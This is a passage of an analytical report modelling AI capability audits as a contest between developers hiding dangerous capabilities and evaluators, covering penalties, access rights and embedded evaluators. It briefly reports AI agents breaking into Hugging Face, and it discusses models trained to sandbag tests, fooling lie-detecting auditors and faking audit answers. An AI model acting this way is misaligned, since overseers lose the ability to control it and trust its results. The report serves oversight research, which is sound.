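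| 200 | 11% | 22.2 | 19.8 | 42.0 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 6% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 24.4 | 23.8 | 48.2 | 13.1 |

A hider with ten times as much at stake buys about 50 percent more concealment, and the evaluator almost stops auditing. The hider's expected loss hardly rises, because the loss becomes less likely nearly as fast as it grows.

The limit moves if something other than $V_d$ changes. If the evaluator had more than 128 to gain from a discovery, or concealment cost more than 0.64 per unit, a large enough penalty would lead some developers to disclose. Commitment removes the limit. For example, with a price of 0.5, raising $V_d$ from 100 to 400 would cut the cost of deterring all hiding from 16 to about 2.8.

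Distefano and Reito find a different limit in their tax model. When everyone evades, both sides' efforts depend only on the tax rate multiplied by the penalty rate. If the penalty rate doubles, a government that wants as much revenue as possible halves the tax rate and collects the same amount. They suggest this helps explain why many countries set surprisingly low penalties. The result matters less for an authority that oversees AI developers, because it is not trying to raise revenue.

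### When tougher enforcement increases offending

A heavier penalty never makes hiding more attractive in the contest with a fixed $V_a$, but it can in other models. According to Friehe and Miceli, this requires concealment to make each unit of enforcement less effective, so that the authority responds to more concealment by enforcing less. If a heavier penalty then leads to a large enough cut in enforcement, offenders expect to lose less than before, and more people offend. In the contest, more concealment also reduces the evaluator's effort whenever the evaluator is behind, but never by enough to make hiding more attractive.

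Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, finds that more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests and possibly more crimes, even when the largest fine is still best for society. Both can be true because these models count offenders' gains as part of society's welfare, so the best number of crimes is above zero and an authority can deter too many. That reasoning makes little sense for a capability that could do enormous harm.

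Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, extend the warning from punishment to enforcement effort. An offender who faces more of either can give up crime or put more into avoidance, and avoidance can increase enough that crime rises. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) apply a similar argument to price-fixing companies. Tougher penalties encourage them to spend more on avoiding detection, and the lower risk may then lead them to commit a more serious offence. A developer that had already spent money on hiding one capability might likewise go on to build a more dangerous one, because it would already have covered much of the cost of hiding the second.

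*Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models an offender who can develop technology that makes fraud undetectable and an inspector who can invest in research to catch up. High fines or heavy monitoring give the offender a reason to develop the technology, which starts an arms race and can increase the average amount of fraud. Tolerating a little detectable fraud may therefore be better than pushing offenders towards the undetectable kind.

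These possibilities are theoretical and depend on the models' assumptions about detection. In the tax experiment, Bayer and Sutter found no significant effect of fines on evasion or waste, so their results provide no evidence that larger fines made evasion more common.

### Punishing or taxing concealment

Punishing wasteful concealment directly can lead people to cover up the cover-up, according to Sanchirico. A penalty for shredding documents discourages shredding, but it gives those who still shred a reason to hide it. A penalty for hiding the shredding then gives people a reason to conceal that act too. In theory, each further layer of cover-up would need a heavier penalty than the one before. But no court could tell the layers apart reliably, and Sanchirico observes that American sentencing guidelines set lighter penalties for later layers.

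Tabbach and Nussim reach a related conclusion in *Controlling Avoidance*, which compares punishing concealment after the fact with regulating it beforehand, such as by taxing it. Both make concealment more expensive, which is how a tax reduces avoidance and crime. But punishment also gives the offender one more thing to avoid, so it can increase both.

In the contest, suppose the concealment price is 0.5 and the law adds a fixed fine of 40 for concealment. The evaluator can prove concealment only if it finds the capability, so the fine simply raises $V_d$ to 140. Every developer still hides, each spends 18 on concealment instead of 16, and the detection probability falls from 20 to 15 percent (own calculation).

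A tax of 1.5 per unit would instead raise the price that developers pay from 0.5 to 2 and lower the hiding rate to 50 percent. The two sides would use up resources worth 7.5 instead of 16, not counting the tax payments, which are transfers. A smaller tax of 0.5 per unit would raise the detection probability from 20 to 33 percent but deter no one, and the resources used would rise slightly, to 16.7, because the evaluator would search harder.

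One objection to taxing concealment is that regulators often can't see it. Tabbach and Nussim recommend regulation only where it is feasible, and suggest making third parties such as lawyers and accountants liable for helping. Those third parties would then charge more or refuse, which works like a tax on the offender. A developer that trains its models in-house may need few outsiders, so the closest equivalent is to make its own engineers personally liable. They might then refuse to help or demand more pay, but they might also keep quiet about concealment they had already helped with.

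Sanchirico prefers to make concealment less productive. If employees expect copies of documents to help them negotiate with prosecutors, some will secretly keep copies, and the company gains less by destroying its own. Sanchirico warns that making avoidance harder is not enough, because offenders may respond by putting in more effort. The policy has to reduce how much an additional dollar spent on concealment achieves.

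### Making it cheaper to own up

Another approach is to offer a lower penalty to offenders who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give two reasons for this: the authority doesn't have to search for people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that people who report themselves don't spend anything on avoiding detection.

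Suppose concealment costs 1 per unit and a developer has already saved 64 by hiding a capability, perhaps through months of sales without safeguards (own calculation). Continuing to hide it would cost the developer 55.6 in concealment and expected losses. If the authority offers to settle for 55, the developer accepts and concealment spending stops. Audits of the remaining clean reports cost 5.6 per developer, so total spending falls from 22.2 to 5.6.

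However, the scheme works only if the evaluator can commit to searching. Without that commitment, the evaluator will stop searching once every clean report is true, and then no developer will pay 55 to give up a secret it can keep without penalty. The offer also comes too late to stop developers from hiding things in the first place, because a developer that hides something and then settles still ends up 9 ahead.

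Some developers are also better at hiding things than others. In *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes, 2000), the best scheme attracts only the violators who face a high enough risk of being caught. Suppose a more skilful developer pays 0.25 per unit of concealment. Against the same audit, keeping its secret costs only 30.6, so it turns down a settlement of 55. Only the less skilful developer, which the evaluator was more likely to catch anyway, would report itself. An offer of 30 would attract both developers but charge the less skilful one far less than it would accept (own calculation).

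A developer could also report a small problem to hide a large one. Sanchirico raises this objection to Innes's scheme and gives it as one explanation for why companies disclosed a disproportionate number of minor violations under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting programme. An AI developer might volunteer that its model is somewhat good at finding software flaws and hope that the evaluator won't look for anything worse. Reduced penalties would therefore have to cover only the capability the developer reports, and audits of everything else would have to continue.

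Making honesty cheaper from the start avoids some of these problems. Nussim and Tabbach find that improving the legal alternatives to crime, for example through subsidies or training, reduces both crime and avoidance. In an AI audit, this means reducing $G$. At a concealment price of 0.5, where no penalty on developers can end universal hiding, halving $G$ to 32 lowers the hiding rate to 74 percent and total spending from 16 to 10.7 (own calculation). An authority could reduce $G$ by speeding up reviews or paying for part of the safeguards. Weaker safeguards would also reduce $G$ but would allow more of the harm that disclosure is meant to prevent.

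### Paying for audits that find nothing

A government could also require enough auditing to make honesty the better choice for every developer, as *A Contest with the Taxman* recommends under certain conditions. The last column of the break-even table shows the results. At a concealment price of 0.5, the government spends 16 per developer, the same amount the two sides spend together without commitment. But the government learns of all 50 capabilities per 100 developers, instead of 10, so the harm needed to justify the spending falls from 160 to 32.

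At a price of 0.25, committed audits cost more than three times as much as the contest they replace, but they are still worthwhile if each hidden capability does more than about 50 in harm (own calculation).

It is hard to get auditors to do the audits properly. If the government pays them for what they find, they earn nothing once every developer is honest. If it pays them a fixed fee, they have little reason to search hard, because a lazy audit of an honest developer produces the same clean result as a careful one. The government could ask developers to plant known capabilities in test versions of their models and pay auditors partly according to how many they find. It would also need to estimate how much developers gain from hiding capabilities, and if it set the audit effort even slightly too low, developers would hide them.

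### Can concealment be good for society?

In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach (2010) argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding punishment. The expense of concealment deters offenders, and it may replace a punishment that costs society more. Prison is the main example. Sanchirico notes that when the businesswoman Martha Stewart spent five months in prison for obstruction and lying to investigators, society paid for the prison and lost some of her work.

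Concealment can be better than prison as a source of deterrence, but it can't be better than a fine. A fine that makes an offender 1 worse off costs society roughly nothing, because someone else receives the money. If the offender spends 1 on concealment, society loses 1. If prison makes the offender 1 worse off, society loses that 1 and also pays for the prison. Tabbach accordingly finds that the usual case against maximal punishment holds if the only punishment is a fine, but that prison terms should be maximal if the only punishment is prison. Friehe and Miceli disagree about prison, because in their model a shorter sentence may be better, since each additional year costs the public money.

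Courts can't imprison companies and mostly fine them, so Tabbach's premise usually fails for an AI developer. It might hold if the punishment hurt outsiders more than the developer. For example, if an authority ordered a developer to withdraw a model, hospitals and other businesses that relied on it could lose more than the developer. Imprisoning executives would also fit the argument.

Even then, the argument has a further problem in AI audits, because the standard theory of crime assumes that the harm is done before the police start looking. On that assumption, an offender's escape harms society only by weakening deterrence. But a hidden capability can still do harm after the evaluator has failed to find it. A developer that succeeds in concealing one avoids punishment and also prevents the safeguards that discovery would have brought.

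## How do evaluators' access rights change the outcome?

An evaluator can find a hidden capability only if its access lets it look in the right place. Wider access can make each hour of searching more productive, raise the share of hidden capabilities that the evaluator could ever find, or provide evidence that the developer's concealment does not affect. These changes affect total spending differently. In some cases, wider access makes both sides spend more while every developer with the capability still hides it.

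### What can an evaluator be allowed to see?

An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. If the developer also supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, the evaluator can estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. But a model that a developer has trained to fail certain questions gives the same wrong answers as a model that can't answer them. Black-box access reveals the least about the developer's secrets, but it still carries some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train cheaper copies of a model.

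Evaluators can learn more when they have access to a model's internals. A language model calculates its reply in many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. An evaluator who can read these can look for signs that the model worked out an answer it did not give. Even access to the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words makes test results more precise. But an outsider can also use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which developers keep secret. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call limited access of this sort grey-box and full access white-box.

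White-box access includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. If a developer has taught a model to withhold an ability, some extra training may bring it back. Fine-tuning is also riskier for the developer. An evaluator who learns how to remove a model's safeguards has knowledge that would help an attacker, and direct access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would make the weights easier to steal.

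Access to documents and staff lets an evaluator learn what the developer knew. The evaluator can check a report of no problems against the developer's internal test results, or ask the engineers what they trained the model to do. A memo might settle whether a low score was deliberate, which no test of the model can do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and read governance records as well as examine models. However, documents also reveal design and training choices that competitors would like to copy, and an evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally pass on what it has learned.

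What evaluators can do with any kind of access depends on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some external assessments last more than 20 working days. A longer assessment lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong, but the developer has to assign staff to it and may have to delay a release.

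Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks. They suggest reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, and software that lets evaluators run analyses without holding the weights. They draw mostly on practice in other industries and concede that the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow for very large models.

Even generous access leaves gaps in what an auditor can verify. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

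### How much more does an evaluator find?

Experiments can help show whether giving evaluators more access is worthwhile. For three tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the auditor had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor's network was.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, measured as a gap from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor network was reasonably large. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

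The second task was closer to concealment. A dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its network was. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the raw number behind each prediction, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the first.

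In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. A developer who wanted to protect its secrets could therefore have shared one layer and withheld the rest with almost no reduction in the auditor's score.

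That conclusion holds only for lies like those in the training data. On new kinds of lies, the auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the auditors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made this worse, probably because the auditors had learned details specific to one kind of lie. A developer hiding a capability has no reason to use a method the evaluator has practised on.

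Goyal and colleagues tested only one type of auditor on each task, so a better method might achieve more with the same access. The dishonest developer in their tests also never tried to fake the hidden layers. Faking them would be harder than changing an answer from yes to no, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim it is impossible.

### When access makes searching more productive

In the lie-detection task, access partly substituted for extra transcripts. In the contest, this is equivalent to a lower cost of audit effort, $c_a$. If each hour of work achieves twice as much, the evaluator needs half as many hours for the same result.

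Since only the ratio of the two prices matters, halving $c_a$ has the same effect as doubling the price of concealment. Suppose concealment costs 0.5, so that every developer with the capability hides it and total spending is 16. If new access rights double what each hour of auditing achieves, every such developer still hides the capability, and total spending rises to 22.2 because the contest is more even. After a second doubling, half of the developers with the capability disclose it, and total spending drops to 12. Any further improvement reduces total spending again.

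### When access limits what anyone can find

Evaluators can't uncover some things, however long they search, because they aren't allowed to see the evidence. In Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task, for example, an auditor that saw only predictions learned nothing from seeing more of them.

The access ceiling, $q$, is the largest detection probability that the evaluator's access permits. A simple way to add it to the contest is

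$$P = q\,\frac{A}{A+E}.$$

If $q$ is 0.5, half of the hidden capabilities leave no evidence that the evaluator can access. Neither side knows in advance which half, so both spend as if their stakes were half as large. As long as all developers with the capability hide it, total spending is therefore proportional to $q$. The table uses a concealment price of 2 (own calculation).

| Access ceiling, $q$ | Hiding rate | Detection probability | Total spending, $W$ | Share of all developers that hide and escape detection | Spending with commitment |
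|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 12.5 | 37.5% | cannot deter |
| 0.7 | 100% | 35% | 17.5 | 32.5% | 8.8 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 42.5% | 21.3 | 28.8% | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 41.6% | 16.9 | 22.0% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 12 | 15% | 4 |

Raising the ceiling $q$ from 0.5 to 0.85 increases total spending by 70 percent but does not lead any developer to disclose. A search has a better chance of finding something, so the evaluator works harder and developers pay for more concealment. At these prices, hiding costs a developer $75q$ in concealment and expected losses, which reaches the gain of 64 only when $q$ is about 0.853. Above that point, some developers disclose and spending falls quickly.

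Partial access can cost the most without being the worst value. As long as every developer hides capabilities, discoveries increase in proportion to spending, so audits repay their cost if each hidden capability causes more than 100 in harm, whether the ceiling is 0.5 or 0.85. With full access, the break-even harm falls to 34.

Wider access never hurts an evaluator that can commit to its audit effort in advance. When the ceiling is below 0.64, the evaluator can't deter anyone, because a hider would lose less than the 64 it gains even if the search were unlimited. Above 0.64, every increase in the ceiling reduces the auditing needed for deterrence. A government that wants to expand access gradually could therefore avoid the expensive middle stage by requiring a fixed amount of auditing at the same time.

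The drop in spending near full access also depends on the price of concealment. If the price is 0.5 instead of 2, total spending rises steadily from 8 at an access ceiling of 0.5 to 16 at full access, because even full access doesn't deter anyone.

### Can more queries make up for limited access?

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) tested whether an auditor that can only send queries could overcome concealment by sending more of them. The paper considers a hypothetical platform whose model favours one group of people. The platform changes just enough of its answers to the auditor to look fair, while its users still get the biased ones.

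The auditor's defence is a private set of cases whose right answers it already knows. A platform that changes many answers will get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor treats too many errors as a sign of cheating. The set has to be private because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

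They then measured the largest bias a platform could hide without exceeding the permitted number of errors. In two experiments, models used US census data for Minnesota to predict whether people had a job, and the auditor compared racial groups. In two others, a model judged details in photographs of celebrities, such as whether the person was smiling, and the auditor compared men and women. The number of audit samples ranged from 100 to 5,000.

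The bias that the platform could hide shrank to zero with more samples only in the smiling task. In the other three cases, the platform could still hide some bias even when the auditor used 5,000 samples. The auditor has to tolerate some errors because honest models make them too, and a dishonest platform can keep its changed answers within that allowance. With more samples, the auditor can estimate the error rate more precisely, but the allowance stays the same. Smiles are easy to judge, so honest models make few errors in that task and the auditor can be strict.

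The experiments favour the platform because it receives all the audit questions at once and knows that they come from an auditor. An auditor might do better with a surprise check or questions disguised as ordinary use. Bias also differs from a dangerous capability, and for many dangerous tasks an evaluator has no list of answers that an honest model should give. But extra money may well stop helping an evaluator whose access remains restricted.

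### When access reaches evidence the developer can't alter

Concealment usually works against particular kinds of search. Volkswagen's software lowered emissions during laboratory tests, but researchers detected higher emissions when they drove the cars on the road. An engineer who tells an evaluator what the company trained a model to do can also expose concealment, because training a model to fail tests doesn't change what the engineer knows.

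Suppose such a channel exposes a hidden capability with probability $b$, no matter how much the developer spends on concealment. The evaluator searches in the usual way as well, without waiting to hear what the channel brings. The detection probability is then

$$P = b + (1-b)\,\frac{A}{A+E}.$$

At a concealment price of 2 and without such a channel, half of the developers with the capability hide it, and total spending is 12. If $b$ is 0.1, the hiding rate falls to 41 percent and total spending to 8.6. If $b$ is 0.2, they fall to 33 percent and 5.7 (own calculation). These totals exclude the cost of running the channel. Unlike a higher ceiling, the channel never increases other spending in this model, because it makes the outcome depend less on concealment and searching.

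The channel also allows penalties on developers to end universal hiding at a concealment price of 0.5, where no penalty could do so otherwise. If the channel exposes one hidden capability in ten, a developer with a stake above 640 no longer gains from hiding, even if the evaluator never searches.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models companies that sell AI systems to other businesses. The seller decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer can monitor the system, but has less reason to do so if switching to another supplier would be expensive. In the model, the seller makes its system only as auditable as the buyer's rules require, because more openness costs money and exposes it to penalties. Evaluators may therefore get only the minimum access that the law requires.

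In the model's worked example, harm occurs 37 percent of the time when switching is difficult and nobody has independent audit rights. Easier switching lowers this to 27 percent, and adding independent audits that the seller can't suppress lowers it to zero. The example gives these audits the same weight as certain detection, which makes the last result less impressive. About 42 percent of that weight would be enough to eliminate the harm (own calculation). The inputs are invented, so none of these figures is a forecast.

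### How developers respond to new access

A developer can influence its ceiling. Heyes, in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, studies firms that decide how difficult they are to inspect. A polluting factory can build dummy sections to pass inspection. If inspectors must work from outside the fence and their instruments lose accuracy with distance, it can buy the surrounding land to keep them farther away. It can also challenge inspection methods in court. In the 1980s, a large chemical company took its challenge to the US environmental regulator's aerial photography to the Supreme Court, which allowed only standard cameras.

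According to Heyes, more thorough inspections encourage firms to choose technology that is easier to inspect, because hiding works less well against a thorough inspector. More frequent inspections may do the opposite, because a firm that expects more visits has more to gain from being hard to inspect. If it hides well enough, it may take less care to avoid pollution than before. Heyes therefore recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than the usual theory would suggest. In an AI audit, this would mean preferring one deep examination with access to internals and records to several rounds of queries.

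The argument depends on a more thorough search always reducing what an additional unit of concealment achieves. Under the ratio formula, this is true only when the evaluator already finds more than half of what developers hide (own calculation). If the evaluator finds less than half, a more thorough search makes extra concealment more worthwhile. Heyes's advice is therefore least certain for weak evaluators, who might most want to follow it.

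Firms also respond slowly because rebuilding a factory takes time. More frequent inspections may look successful at first, then lose part of their effect as firms replace old equipment with kinds that are harder to inspect. The benefits of more thorough inspections grow over time for the same reason. AI developers train new models every few months and could probably adapt much faster, so the early results of a new access right may be weak evidence of its lasting effect.

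A developer can also respond by moving the problem to where the auditor is less likely to see it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that receives statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor must choose which statistics to receive with less noise and follow up. The developer knows this plan and puts its safety work where the auditor will look.

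In one example, a system can cause three equally large harms, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor treats them alike, the developer reduces each from 1 to 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 but leaves the others at 0.95. Total harm weighted by importance is then 5 percent lower, although the unweighted sum is slightly higher (own calculation). An auditor with limited access can therefore benefit from choosing which harms to observe less closely, as long as it knows which matter most. Burnat and Davidson stress that the result depends on the case and that they have no evidence that such privacy-limited AI audits already take place.

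The same thing happens with taxes. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found that when Ecuador's tax authority could see more of firms' revenue, the firms reported more revenue but offset it with higher reported costs, which were harder to check.

In the contest, a developer lowers the ceiling $q$ by moving evidence out of the evaluator's reach. If every developer with the capability lowered it from 0.85 to 0.5, each would gain about 26 from hiding, up from almost nothing, before subtracting the cost of moving the evidence (own calculation). Total spending would fall from 21.3 to 12.5, but more capabilities would stay hidden.

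### What rights do evaluators have now?

The European Commission has the strongest legal power, and it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It may use this power only if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale. In those cases, the Commission can get more access than evaluators would otherwise have. Even if it rarely does so, developers can't rule out the possibility when they decide whether to hide something.

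Routine evaluations in Europe rely more on the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but Charnock and colleagues say the Code doesn't specify what such access involves in practice. They interpret best practice as queries and minimal information, and the more innovative option as white-box access with comprehensive information. If they are right, a developer can keep its promise while giving evaluators very little, and Burnat and Davidson's model of sellers predicts that many would.

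NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA as signatories of the White House accord of September 2026. The companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and one page long, and it does not say how the reviews should work, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out. It does not give evaluators any particular access, so on its own it doesn't change any number in the model.

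Mandatory incident reporting could provide information that developers can't conceal, if people outside the company can see the incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of leading AI companies.

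### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If both companies kept these promises in full, all three changes would happen at once: evaluators would search more productively, the limit on what they could find would rise, and they would hear from people whose knowledge the company can't easily edit.

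OpenAI began its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. This is far more access than querying a model gives them.

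But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot seems much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the pilot, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

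The restriction on conversations probably hinders the detection of concealment the most. An employee who wants to report a hidden capability is unlikely to do so if the employer will learn about the conversation. OpenAI has other reasons to control these conversations, such as protecting trade secrets, but the effect on $b$ is the same.

The assessments also address questions that OpenAI itself wants answered, rather than checking a clean report. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The pilot may therefore be good at finding models that sandbag on their own, but it may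 do little to expose a developer that is hiding something.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, but it is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

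Commercial ties can affect the contest by reducing $V_a$, the evaluator's gain from a discovery. In the example, if this gain is halved, the evaluator no longer keeps any developer honest at a concealment price of 2, but access that made each hour of searching twice as productive would offset the reduction (own calculation). Nobody has shown that Accenture's business with Anthropic affects Faculty's work, and an evaluator with a reputation to protect may gain a lot from being strict.

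### Who decides what gets published?

A discovery harms a developer less if few people hear about it. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Some contracts prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic responded that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to conclude and publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

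If such control let a developer keep a hidden capability out of the news, it would mainly lower $V_d$. Once $V_d$ fell below the gain from hiding (64 in the example), no amount of access could make the developer disclose. A confidential report to a regulator that can impose penalties would avoid much of this problem while protecting trade secrets.

To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers agreed seven questions with the company in advance and could not query the main model involved. The visit was planned for two days, but Reuters reports that the researchers stayed longer after noticing gaps in the data, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

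OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

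## How does greater detection capacity change the outcome?

Detection capacity determines how much an evaluator can learn from the evidence it has access to. Capacity can grow because each unit of auditing takes fewer resources, because audits become more accurate, or because more evaluators take part. These three changes have different effects on the contest.

### Cheaper audits

Lowering the cost of audit effort, $c_a$, works like giving the evaluator access that makes searching more productive. Suppose that at first every developer with the capability hides it and the evaluator is behind. As $c_a$ falls, total spending rises at first, then drops once some developers disclose.

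Total spending can stay above its starting level until audits become much cheaper. Suppose concealment costs 0.5 per unit and audit effort costs $c_a = 1$, so that total spending is 16. As audits get cheaper, total spending climbs to 24 at $c_a = 0.375$ and returns to 16 only at $c_a = 0.3$, a 70 percent cut in the cost of audit effort (own calculation). Spending is then the same as at the start, but the share of all developers that hide successfully has halved from 40 to 20 percent.

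A better tool may also increase the evaluator's spending. At the peak, the evaluator spends 12 per developer instead of 8. Each unit of effort costs less than half as much, but the evaluator puts four times as much effort into each clean report. A government that paid for the tool to save money would be disappointed unless the evaluator could commit, in which case the cost of deterring all hiding would fall in proportion to $c_a$, from 16 to 4.8 in this example.

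Under the other detection formula, $P = a(1-e)$, the expensive stage doesn't depend on who is ahead. If the stakes are equal, any cut in the cost of auditing raises total spending as long as every developer with the capability hides it (own calculation).

### More accurate audits

An audit can miss a hidden capability or flag one that doesn't exist. Reducing misses, like raising the access ceiling, increases spending until some developers disclose, and then spending falls. The contest leaves out false alarms, which become a bigger problem as audits deter more developers.

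Suppose audits wrongly flag one in ten of the developers that have nothing to hide, and both prices are 1 (own calculation). Out of 100 developers, 50 hide a capability. The evaluator finds about 17 of them and raises 5 false alarms, so roughly three in four flags are correct. If the price of audit effort falls to a quarter, only 10 developers still hide a capability. The evaluator finds 4 of them but still raises 5 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are now wrong, even though the audits are no less accurate.

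This affects whether the evaluator will act on a flag. If a correct accusation gains it 100, making accusations is worthwhile only if each wrong one loses it no more than about 333 in the first case, or 80 in the second. An evaluator that fears lawsuits or losing its access might therefore stop making accusations just when deterrence had begun to work, and developers could go back to hiding things. Reducing false alarms matters most where few developers hide anything.

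*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) separates the price of an audit from its accuracy in a different setting, where an administrator repeatedly pays an agency in advance for public projects. Some agencies always carry out the work, while opportunistic ones keep the money when no audit is planned. The administrator audits a doubtful agency until an audit either exposes it or improves its reputation enough that the administrator audits only some later projects.

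When audits get cheaper, the administrator demands a better reputation before it relaxes its scrutiny. Suppose 60 percent of agencies are honest. If an audit costs a fifth of a project's benefit, 37.5 percent of the opportunistic agencies keep their funding in the long run. If it costs a tenth, only 17 percent do (own calculation from the model's equilibrium). The administrator is better off, but agencies complete fewer projects, because even opportunistic agencies carry out projects they know are subject to audit. If audits instead detect more at the same cost, just as many agencies keep their funding, and they complete more projects.

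An authority that judged cheaper audits by the amount of work delivered would think the audits had failed, even though they had saved it money.

### More auditors

Adding a second evaluator may not increase the total amount of auditing. Suppose two public institutes care only whether someone finds the hidden capability, not who finds it. With both prices at 1, a single evaluator spends 11.1 on each clean report, and two such institutes together also spend 11.1 because each relies on the other's work (own calculation).

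Competition between evaluators changes this. In the next table, the evaluator that makes the discovery takes the whole gain of 100, and each evaluator's chance of making it is proportional to its share of the total effort (own calculation).

| Competing evaluators | Hiding rate | Detection probability | Total spending, $W$ | Share of all developers that hide and escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
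| 1 | 100% | 33% | 22.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 28.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 40% | 25.1 | 26% |
| Very many | 67% | 40% | 21.3 | 20% |

Competing evaluators each search partly to beat the others to the discovery, so together they search harder than one would. The second evaluator raises total spending by a quarter without persuading any developer to disclose. Later evaluators deter some hiding, with diminishing effect, but the hiding rate never drops below 67 percent. With a single evaluator, halving the cost of auditing would lower the rate to 50 percent.

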